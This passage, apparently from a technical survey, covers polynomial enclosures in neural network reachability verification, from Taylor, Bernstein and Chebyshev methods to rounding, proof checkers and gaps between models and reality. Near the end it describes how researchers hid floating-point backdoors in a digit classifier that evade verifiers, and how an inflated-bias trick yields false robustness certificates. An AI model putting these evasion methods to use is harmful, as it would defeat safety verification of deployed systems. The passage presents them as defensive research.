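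(largest sampled error) + L(b − a)/m.

For the single neuron, L = 1/4 and b − a = 0.1828. With 100 samples, the added term is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is 29 times the second-order Taylor remainder. Shrinking it to match takes about 2,900 samples. The bound is loose because it uses only the sigmoid's steepest slope, whereas the Lagrange remainder uses the sigmoid's exact third derivative.

*ReachNN* (2019) applied this method to a whole neural network controller, treating it as one function of its inputs. This handles any mixture of activations, including ReLU and tanh together. But dividing each input's range into m cells requires mⁿ samples for a network with n inputs. With 100 cells per input, that is 10,000 samples for two inputs and 100 million for four.

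On two systems with two state variables each, ReachNN verified a sigmoid controller in 779 and 280 seconds, while the original Verisig returned "unknown". On two other systems where both succeeded, Verisig took 27 and 7 seconds, and ReachNN took 1,467 and 253 seconds. On a system with four state variables, Verisig found a proof in 34 seconds, while ReachNN ran for nine hours without finding one.

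Huang and colleagues avoided the growth in samples by fitting a Bernstein polynomial to each neuron's activation function, which has only one input. Their tool, POLAR, combines the neurons with Taylor-model arithmetic. Its successor, POLAR-Express, needs no sampling for ReLU. A Bernstein polynomial p never lies below a convex function, and for ReLU the largest gap is p(0), at the corner. Lowering p by half this gap gives an exact remainder of ±p(0)/2.

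### The error after composition

An enclosure that fits the sigmoid more tightly can still give a looser result in the network, because its polynomial also passes on any error ±r already in the pre-activation. To first order, the new remainder is

S·r + R,

where S is the polynomial's largest slope in absolute value and R is its largest error.

On [−1, 1], the fourth-order Taylor polynomial has S = 0.25 and R = 0.0019. The fourth-order Bernstein polynomial is flatter, with S = 0.238, but has a larger R of 0.0044. The Taylor polynomial therefore gives the smaller error bound until r reaches about 0.2. In Taylor-model arithmetic, the Bernstein polynomial becomes better at an even smaller r, because the arithmetic bounds the effect of r on each power separately and the Taylor polynomial has the larger cubic coefficient. That larger coefficient also accounts for much of the 2 percent difference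 in the earlier example with two sigmoid enclosures.

On wide intervals the slopes differ much more. The Taylor polynomial 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48 has a slope of −0.75 at z = 4, where the sigmoid is almost flat. It can therefore pass on three-quarters of an incoming error, while the sigmoid passes on at most one-quarter, and it adds its own error of 0.82. The Bernstein polynomial's slope on [−4, 4] never exceeds 0.16.

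This is why POLAR chooses between the two polynomials only after the substitution, which requires extra computation for each neuron. The choice is still local, so the polynomial with a slightly larger remainder could lead to a tighter output, depending on the later layers.

### Chebyshev polynomials and the Bernstein ellipse

Chebyshev interpolation also uses function values instead of derivatives, but it makes the polynomial pass through them exactly. At order N on an interval with midpoint m and half-width w, the N + 1 points are

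m + w·cos((2i + 1)π/(2N + 2)), for i = 0, …, N.

They lie closer together near the ends of the interval, where interpolation through evenly spaced points tends to go wrong.

The interpolation error formula resembles the Lagrange remainder, but it replaces the factor (x − m)ᴺ⁺¹ with the product of the distances from x to the interpolation points. The Taylor factor can be as large as wᴺ⁺¹, while the product for Chebyshev points never exceeds wᴺ⁺¹/2ᴺ, so the same bound on the derivative gives an error bound 2ᴺ times smaller. For the single neuron at order 2, the bound falls from 1.58 × 10⁻⁵ to about 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. The neuron's total remainder hardly changes, because the sensor alone contributes 5 × 10⁻⁴.

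The table compares the largest errors for one sigmoid.

| Enclosure | On [−1, 1] | On [−4, 4] |
|---|---|---|
| Exact range | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Two parallel lines | 0.0046 | 0.10 |
| Taylor, order 4 | 0.0019 | 0.82 |
| Bernstein, order 4 | 0.0044 | 0.092 |
| Chebyshev, order 4 | 0.0001 | 0.031 |

On the wider interval, the polynomials' errors differ by larger factors at higher orders. Xie and Alanwar calculated errors of 2.1 for Taylor, 0.059 for Bernstein and 0.0018 for Chebyshev at order 8. At order 32, the errors are about 700, 0.019 and 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

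A Taylor series converges in a disc in the complex plane centred on the interval's midpoint. It fails on a wide interval because a disc that covers the interval also contains the sigmoid's poles at ±iπ. Chebyshev interpolation only needs the sigmoid to be analytic in a Bernstein ellipse, whose foci are the ends of the interval. For an interval of half-width w, the ellipse has half-axes w(ρ + 1/ρ)/2 along the real line and w(ρ − 1/ρ)/2 across it, where ρ > 1. As ρ approaches 1, the ellipse shrinks onto the interval, so some ellipse always fits between the poles.

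If the function has no singularity in the ellipse and its absolute value there is at most M, the error is at most

4M·ρ^(−N)/(ρ − 1).

For an interval centred at zero, the ellipse reaches the sigmoid's poles at

ρ* = π/w + √(1 + π²/w²).

At w = 4 this is 2.06, so each additional order roughly halves the error. Solving the bound for N gives the order that guarantees a tolerance tol:

N ≥ log(4M/((ρ − 1)·tol))/log ρ, for any ρ below ρ*.

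On very wide intervals, log ρ* is close to π/w, so the required order grows roughly in proportion to the width. Some finite order is enough for any width, but a high-order polynomial in several state variables has many terms.

The proved bounds are much looser than the polynomials' actual errors. With a tolerance of one millionth, Xie and Alanwar could certify a half-width of about 5.1 at order 32 and 5.7 at order 48. Judging by how fast the Chebyshev coefficients shrink, the order-48 polynomial should stay within that tolerance up to a half-width of about 11. The looseness comes from M, which the verifier has to bound over a region that comes close to the poles.

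### Gains in closed loops

Xie and Alanwar tested Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials in the same program, changing nothing else. For each system, they looked for the largest starting set that the program could follow to the end of the run. The table gives the half-width of the Chebyshev set divided by that of the Taylor set, both at order 4.

| System | Nonlinear part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| TORA | sigmoid and tanh controllers | 1.25–1.67 |
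| Damped oscillator | 1/(1 + x²) | 1.11–1.22 |
| Oscillator with a gate | sigmoid | 1.09–1.16 |
| Pendulum | sine | 1.07–1.16 |
| Cruise control | tanh controller | 1.05 |
| Orbit | x^(−3/2) | 1.02 |
| Van der Pol and Duffing oscillators | polynomials only | 1.00 |

The methods tie exactly in the last row because the plant is polynomial, so the program has nothing to approximate. The sine has no poles, so its Taylor series converge on every interval and the predicted gain in width is less than a factor of two. For the systems with poles, the gains are far below the factor of 16 in the error bound, largely because repeated boxing of the accumulated error limits both methods.

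A modest difference in width can still mean a much larger set, since TORA has four state variables and a set 1.67 times as wide in every direction has nearly eight times the volume. Chebyshev enclosures also lasted longer than Taylor enclosures from the same starting set. With TORA's tanh controller and a starting set 88 times the published half-width, the fourth-order Chebyshev enclosure lasted 25 control steps, while the Taylor enclosure lasted 17 at order 4 and 18 at order 8.

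The choice of polynomial changed the verdict on two systems, the damped oscillator and the oscillator with a gate. The state had to stay within ±3.2 for 100 steps and end within ±0.5. With Taylor polynomials, the enclosures blew up at steps 17 and 21, and the verifier returned "unknown". With Chebyshev polynomials, it proved both properties. Xie and Alanwar chose these starting sets to lie between the limits of the two methods, so the results show that such cases exist but not how common they are. With smaller starting sets, both methods succeeded on both systems.

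At the published settings of TORA, cruise control and another standard benchmark, B1, both methods proved the required properties. Their enclosures agreed to eight significant digits because the starting sets are so small that the sigmoid's approximation error hardly matters. TORA's state has to stay within ±2. With limits up to 2.5, the two methods could handle the same starting sets, because the true trajectories already filled the allowed range. Chebyshev polynomials did better only at limits of 4 or more. At a limit of 48, they could handle starting sets at least 1.30 times as wide with the sigmoid controller and 1.56 times as wide with the tanh controller.

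All of these proofs concern a discrete-time model that advances the plant with a fixed numerical formula. A proof for the continuous motion would also have to account for the formula's error and cover the times between steps, but this extra work is the same for both polynomials.

### Gains in classifiers

In a classifier, error builds up only through the layers, because there is no plant. Xie and Alanwar trained tanh networks with 200 neurons per layer to separate the three arms of a spiral in the plane. They tried to prove that the prediction stays the same within a box of half-width ε around each point of a grid. The table gives the share of the plane left without a proof.

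| Hidden layers | ε | Taylor, order 4 | Chebyshev, order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 24.7% | 23.6% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46.5% | 39.6% |
| 6 | 0.08 | 19.1% | 18.0% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 35.9% | 31.2% |
| 6 | 0.18 | 58.0% | 52.0% |

No method could bring these shares to zero, since a box that crosses the boundary between two arms contains points with different predictions. The advantage of Chebyshev polynomials grows with the width of the box, but not always with depth. It is larger for the deeper network at ε = 0.12 but slightly smaller at ε = 0.18. With three layers and ε = 0.12, splitting each box in two lowers the Taylor share to 22.1 percent, a greater improvement than changing the polynomial. However, splitting doubles the work, and it can also be used with Chebyshev polynomials.

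The test on MNIST handwritten digits varied the brightness and contrast of each image. Verification with Chebyshev polynomials covered a larger change than with Taylor polynomials for all 60 test digits, by 12 percent on average. For contrast changes of up to 30 percent, the prediction was proved unchanged for 58 digits with Chebyshev polynomials and 52 with Taylor. Each image has 784 pixels, but the set of images depends on only these two variables. If every pixel could vary independently, the polynomials would need 784 variables, and a dense representation would become impractical.

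### The strength of the Taylor baseline

Loose Taylor remainder bounds accounted for much of the advantage that Chebyshev polynomials had in the first version of the comparison. In the early closed-loop runs, Chebyshev polynomials handled starting sets 1.33 to 1.38 times as wide as Taylor polynomials did, and on the spiral they left 10 to 20 percentage points less of the plane without a proof. The Taylor remainder bounds in those runs were 9 to 30 times larger than the true errors for sigmoid gates. After Xie and Alanwar added bounds based on the exact derivatives, the closed-loop ratios fell to between 1.09 and 1.22, and the gaps on the spiral shrank to between five and seven points.

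On the pendulum, the improved baseline handled starting sets 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide as JuliaReach's Taylor-model method did, although JuliaReach solves the harder problem of enclosing the continuous motion. The remaining bias probably works against Chebyshev, because at low orders its bounds can be up to ten times looser than the Taylor bounds relative to the true errors. Tighter proofs for Chebyshev polynomials could therefore widen the gap again.

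## What a proof based on over-approximation guarantees

The computed set contains every state the system can reach, so if it doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the system can't reach an unsafe state and the verdict is "proved". If the sets do overlap, the verifier answers "unknown", because the overlap may consist only of states that the approximation added. Xie and Alanwar write that such an answer "carries no information". In one of their tests, a pendulum stayed within its limits in all 50,000 simulated trajectories, but every method they tried returned "unknown" because the computed sets extended beyond those limits.

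A proof that the system reaches a goal must show that the whole computed set lies inside the goal region at the required time. If the set only partly overlaps the region, the system may end up outside it.

Sound tools can return different verdicts on the same problem without contradicting each other. For the tanh controller of B1, a system with two state variables, Verisig 2.0 produced a proof, while Ivanov and colleagues got only "unknown" from ReachNN* and NNV. If one tool proved the property and another produced a trajectory that violates it, the results would contradict each other, and at least one tool would contain an error or be analysing a different model.

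### One safe system, two verdicts

In the one-variable loop x⁺ = x + u with u = 1/2 − σ(2x), states that start in [−0.2, 0.2] have an exact range of [−0.10131, 0.10131] after one step.

The second derivative of σ is zero at zero, so its Taylor polynomials of order 1 and order 2 around zero are the same. Both give x/2 for the next state, but the remainder is ±0.0038 at order 1 and ±0.0013 at order 2. The table shows the verdicts for three safety limits on the next state.

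| Limit | True answer | Order 1, range ±0.1038 | Order 2, range ±0.1013 | Polynomial alone, range ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.105 | safe | proved | proved | "safe" |
| ±0.102 | safe | unknown | proved | "safe" |
| ±0.1005 | unsafe | unknown | unknown | "safe" (wrong) |

The system is safe at a limit of ±0.102, but only the smaller error margin is enough to prove it. At ±0.1005, the system is unsafe, and neither Taylor order gives a false proof. The polynomial without its remainder wrongly shows the system to be safe at this limit, even though it is accurate to within 0.0014, because its range is that of a different controller, u = −x/2.

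The order therefore affects how many true properties the verifier can prove, but not whether its proofs are valid. The containment proof for the layer algorithm requires only that each remainder contain the difference between the activation and its polynomial. Xie and Alanwar state this as a lemma for any choice of polynomial, so on the two systems where changing the polynomial turned "unknown" into "proved", both verdicts were sound. Even a diverging Taylor polynomial does not lead to a false proof if its remainder is valid, because the computed set becomes so wide that the verifier returns "unknown".

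### Invalid remainders and rounding

This guarantee fails if the remainder is derived for only part of the interval. In the loop above, the order-2 error in the next state lies between 0 and 0.0013 when x is positive. If the verifier used this interval for negative x as well, it would compute a range of [−0.1, 0.1013] and produce a false proof that the state never falls below −0.1005, when it reaches −0.1013. The single-neuron example in the 2020 article by Ivanov and colleagues contains this kind of mistake.

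Rounding can also make a remainder invalid. Verifiers usually compute with double-precision numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. To keep an interval valid, the verifier rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. A polynomial coefficient is a single number, so the verifier treats the rounded coefficient as exact and adds the effect of the rounding error to the remainder.

*A constructive computer-assisted existence proof for a Calabi–Yau metric* (2026), a proof in geometry that uses Taylor models, follows this rule in every operation. If the variables lie within a distance δ of zero, an error in the coefficient of a degree-n term adds δⁿ times that error to the remainder. For example, the double-precision value of 1/3 is off by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. If that value is the coefficient of a cubic term and δ = 0.1, the error adds only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ to the remainder.

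Rounding matters more when two large numbers nearly cancel, because the leading digits disappear and the rounding errors remain. The geometry proof runs the steps with the largest cancellations in triple-double arithmetic, which represents each number as a sum of three double-precision numbers. Ivanov and colleagues warn that shrink wrapping with a matrix inverse may leave a remainder because of rounding errors in the inversion.

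### Proofs that a separate program can check

Correct mathematics does not rule out mistakes in the code. *A library of Taylor models for PVS automatic proof checker* argues that programs contain bugs however carefully people specify and test them, so it builds Taylor models inside a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. Later work extends this to differential equations, including a method in the proof assistant Rocq, described in *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (2025), that approximates solutions of polynomial differential equations with Taylor models. Fabian Immler verified a complete solver whose enclosures cover both rounding and discretisation errors, according to *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026).

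A whole reachability tool is hard to verify in this way because the fastest ones are large programs in C++, Matlab or Julia, full of floating-point arithmetic. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) instead leaves the fast tool unverified but requires it to output a proof with its answer, which a separate program checks. Developers of logic solvers already use this approach. The proofs are written in differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for systems that follow differential equations. If the checker is correct, it will reject any invalid proof that a bug in the fast tool produces.

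Work on this checker uncovered soundness bugs in two existing implementations of Taylor-model reachability. This is good evidence that the risk is real, even in tools researchers rely on.

The method covers polynomial differential equations. The first version of Verisig turned each sigmoid into such an equation, so a checker of this kind might suit its encoding. For the faster Taylor method, a checker would have to confirm each sigmoid's error bound separately. *Dandelion* (2022) is a verified checker for a closely related task, confirming the error bound of a polynomial that replaces an elementary function. It first replaces the function with a very accurate Taylor series, so that only polynomials remain, and then validates the bound with Sturm's theorem, which counts the real roots of a polynomial in an interval. It also works for Chebyshev approximations.

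### The network that actually runs

All these checks apply to a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network computes in floating point, where the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next representable number after 2²⁴ is 2²⁴ + 2, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

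In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used sums like this to hide a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. They added neurons that activate the backdoor and change the predicted digit when additions are done with a certain precision or in a certain order. The network's accuracy was 98.11 percent with the backdoor inactive and 0.11 percent with it active.

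They then ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images. All ten missed both the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of three backdoors that depended on the order of additions. The switch in the order-dependent backdoor adds 512 ones, then a huge number ω, then −ω. In this order the sum is 512, and interval arithmetic in the same order gives exactly 512. If the hardware adds ω first, rounding discards each 1 and the sum is 0.

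All ten configurations detected the easiest order-dependent backdoor, and four detected the intermediate one. Szász and colleagues attribute those four detections to luck. In practice, the intermediate backdoor activated in one of eight combinations of software library, processor type and batch size, and the hardest activated in none.

Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still analyse the ideal network. Szász and colleagues conclude that the verifier must follow the deployed network's order of operations, precision and rounding. This works only if the deployed system always computes in the same order, and graphics processors often do not.

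These networks had been sabotaged, so they do not show how much rounding matters for ordinary networks. Murray (2026) tested both sabotaged and ordinary networks in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The certifier computes a Lipschitz constant L for the gap between two class scores. It certifies an image against all changes of size up to ε if the winning score leads every other by more than L·ε. It uses exact rational arithmetic, and its developers had formally verified the code.

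On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Murray also searched at the standard values, from 0.141 to 0.3, and found none.

Murray then altered the networks, in the MNIST case by adding a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the next. In exact arithmetic the change has almost no effect, but in 32-bit arithmetic it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy barely fell, from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same attack refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 2.5 and 7.9 percent of those issued. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

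Rounding to 32 bits probably changes the output of an ordinary network with moderate weights only slightly. A proof that ignores rounding is much less reassuring if an attacker could have chosen the weights.

To remedy this, Murray separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs for any input in the certified set, and requires a correspondingly larger lead. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted and still took only milliseconds per image. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, but the program that runs is a separate, unverified Python implementation. The theory also assumes that the activation function causes no rounding of its own, which is true of ReLU but not of sigmoid or tanh.

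A Taylor-model verifier can apply the same idea by widening each neuron's remainder. If the deployed activation differs from σ by at most η, the order-2 range in the one-variable loop grows from ±0.10133 to ±(0.10133 + η). The proof for a limit of ±0.102 therefore still holds if η is below about 0.00067. A good 32-bit sigmoid has an η of around 10⁻⁷, which is far below that threshold.

A cheap controller might instead round σ to the nearest multiple of 1/256. Then η is about 0.002, and the verifier returns "unknown". In this case the deployed system is in fact unsafe. At x = 0.2, the controller rounds σ(0.4) = 0.5987 to 153/256 = 0.5977, and the next state is 0.1023, which breaks the limit even though the proof for the ideal controller was valid.

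Finding η requires details of the code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) notes that the behaviour of functions such as tanh depends on which mathematical library the program uses. The error is much easier to bound with CORE-MATH, which aims for correctly rounded results and uses formally verified algorithms.

Rounding can also break properties that a verifier's proof depends on. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), is a substitute for a sigmoid that takes little computation, and it always increases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. Computing a neuron's output range from the activation's values at the two ends of the input range is valid only if the activation never decreases. If rounding can make the deployed function decrease, a verifier that uses this method must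 widen the output range slightly.

In principle, a software verifier could avoid the gap by analysing the code itself. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools were right on 11 percent, wrong on 3 percent, and reached no verdict on the rest. Supplying explicit code for functions such as tanh made little difference. For now, it looks more practical to analyse the ideal network and add a bound on the deviation.

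### The gap between the model and the world

The plant's equations can differ from reality by far more than rounding does. In the racing-car benchmark, the equations include a slip angle β between the direction in which the car points and the direction in which its centre of mass moves:

β = arctan(l_r·tan δ/(l_f + l_r)).

Here δ is the steering angle, and l_f and l_r are the distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles, both 0.225 metres. Ivanov and colleagues set β to zero because Flow* does not support the arctangent. They considered this harmless because slip is usually small at low speeds.

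In this formula, however, β depends only on the steering angle, not on speed. At the maximum steering angle of 15 degrees, β is about 7.6 degrees. Setting it to zero gives the centre of mass the motion of the rear axle, which is 0.225 metres behind it. If both versions of the model start at the same point and follow the same steering commands through a right-angle turn, they end up about 0.225 metres apart in each hallway direction. This difference is not negligible, because the proof required a clearance of 0.3 metres from the walls. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, report that the simplification did not noticeably worsen the model's predictions. That is reassuring, but it does not bound the error. A proof could account for the error by adding a disturbance term large enough to contain the omitted motion.

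The 2019 study also tested real cars. Each of twelve controllers drove ten times in a hallway with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. The car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs with the surfaces covered and in 76 of 120 with them uncovered. The verified model did not include a fault that reflective surfaces can cause, in which a laser beam may never return to the sensor and the sensor data then show open space where there is a wall.

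Verisig had verified seven of the twelve controllers.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

With so few runs, the verified controllers show no clear advantage. One of them was safe in nine out of ten runs when the surfaces were covered, but in none when they were uncovered. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five laser readings near the corner in simulation, the same controller was safe in only 24 percent of runs. These failures do not contradict the proof, which assumed that the car's sensor always worked.

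Such faults can be included in the model. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) trains a model of laser noise on real scans, adds a filter to clean the readings, and verifies the car with both in place. The proof covers more realistic conditions, but it still depends on how well the learned noise model matches the real sensor.

The basic formulation in the 2020 article also assumes that the network computes its output instantly. Ivanov and colleagues note that modelling the delay would require holding the output for that time. At its top speed of 2.4 metres per second, the car travels 2.4 centimetres during a 10-millisecond delay before the new command takes effect.

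### Continuous time

In their discrete-time proofs, Xie and Alanwar advance the plant's state with the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, whose error over a step of length h is of order h⁵. A proof about the continuous motion must add a bound on that error to the remainder at every step and enclose the states between steps.

An oscillator with position x(t) = cos(t − 0.1) shows why a proof must account for both the error of the integration formula and the motion between sampled times. With a step of h = 0.2, the position is 0.995 at t = 0 and t = 0.2 but reaches 1 halfway between them, so a limit of 0.998 holds at both sampled times but is exceeded between them. The error of the Runge–Kutta formula over this step is only about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the motion between samples is by far the larger omission here. Xie and Alanwar point out that existing validated integrators can account for both.

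### What sampling checks can show

Xie and Alanwar checked each of their enclosures at every step against 200,000 random samples and all the corners of the starting set. In 6,223 certified runs, no sampled state left its enclosure. This is weaker evidence than an escape would have been, since a single escape would have shown that something was wrong, as when simulated trajectories left CORA's computed sets for the 12-variable quadrotor.

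If a fraction p of the starting states would escape, n independent random samples will all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 200,000 samples, testing will almost certainly catch a defect that affects one state in 10,000, but it will miss one that affects one in a million 82 percent of the time. More runs help if they trigger the same defect, but a bug that appears only for certain sets or networks may affect few runs.

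Extreme states are especially easy to miss. With four state variables, one starting state in 100 million has every variable in the top 1 percent of its range, so 200,000 random samples have about a 0.2 percent chance of including one. Testing the corners greatly reduces this problem, though the worst state might not be at a corner.

Loose enclosures can also hide mistakes. In Xie and Alanwar's early runs, the Taylor remainders for sigmoid gates were 9 to 30 times larger than the true errors. A bug that divided those remainders by five would have left them valid, so no sample in these runs could have exposed it. The same bug could produce false proofs wherever the bound is tight. Comparing each activation's remainder with its actual error is a more sensitive test, because later steps add looseness that can hide a mistake.
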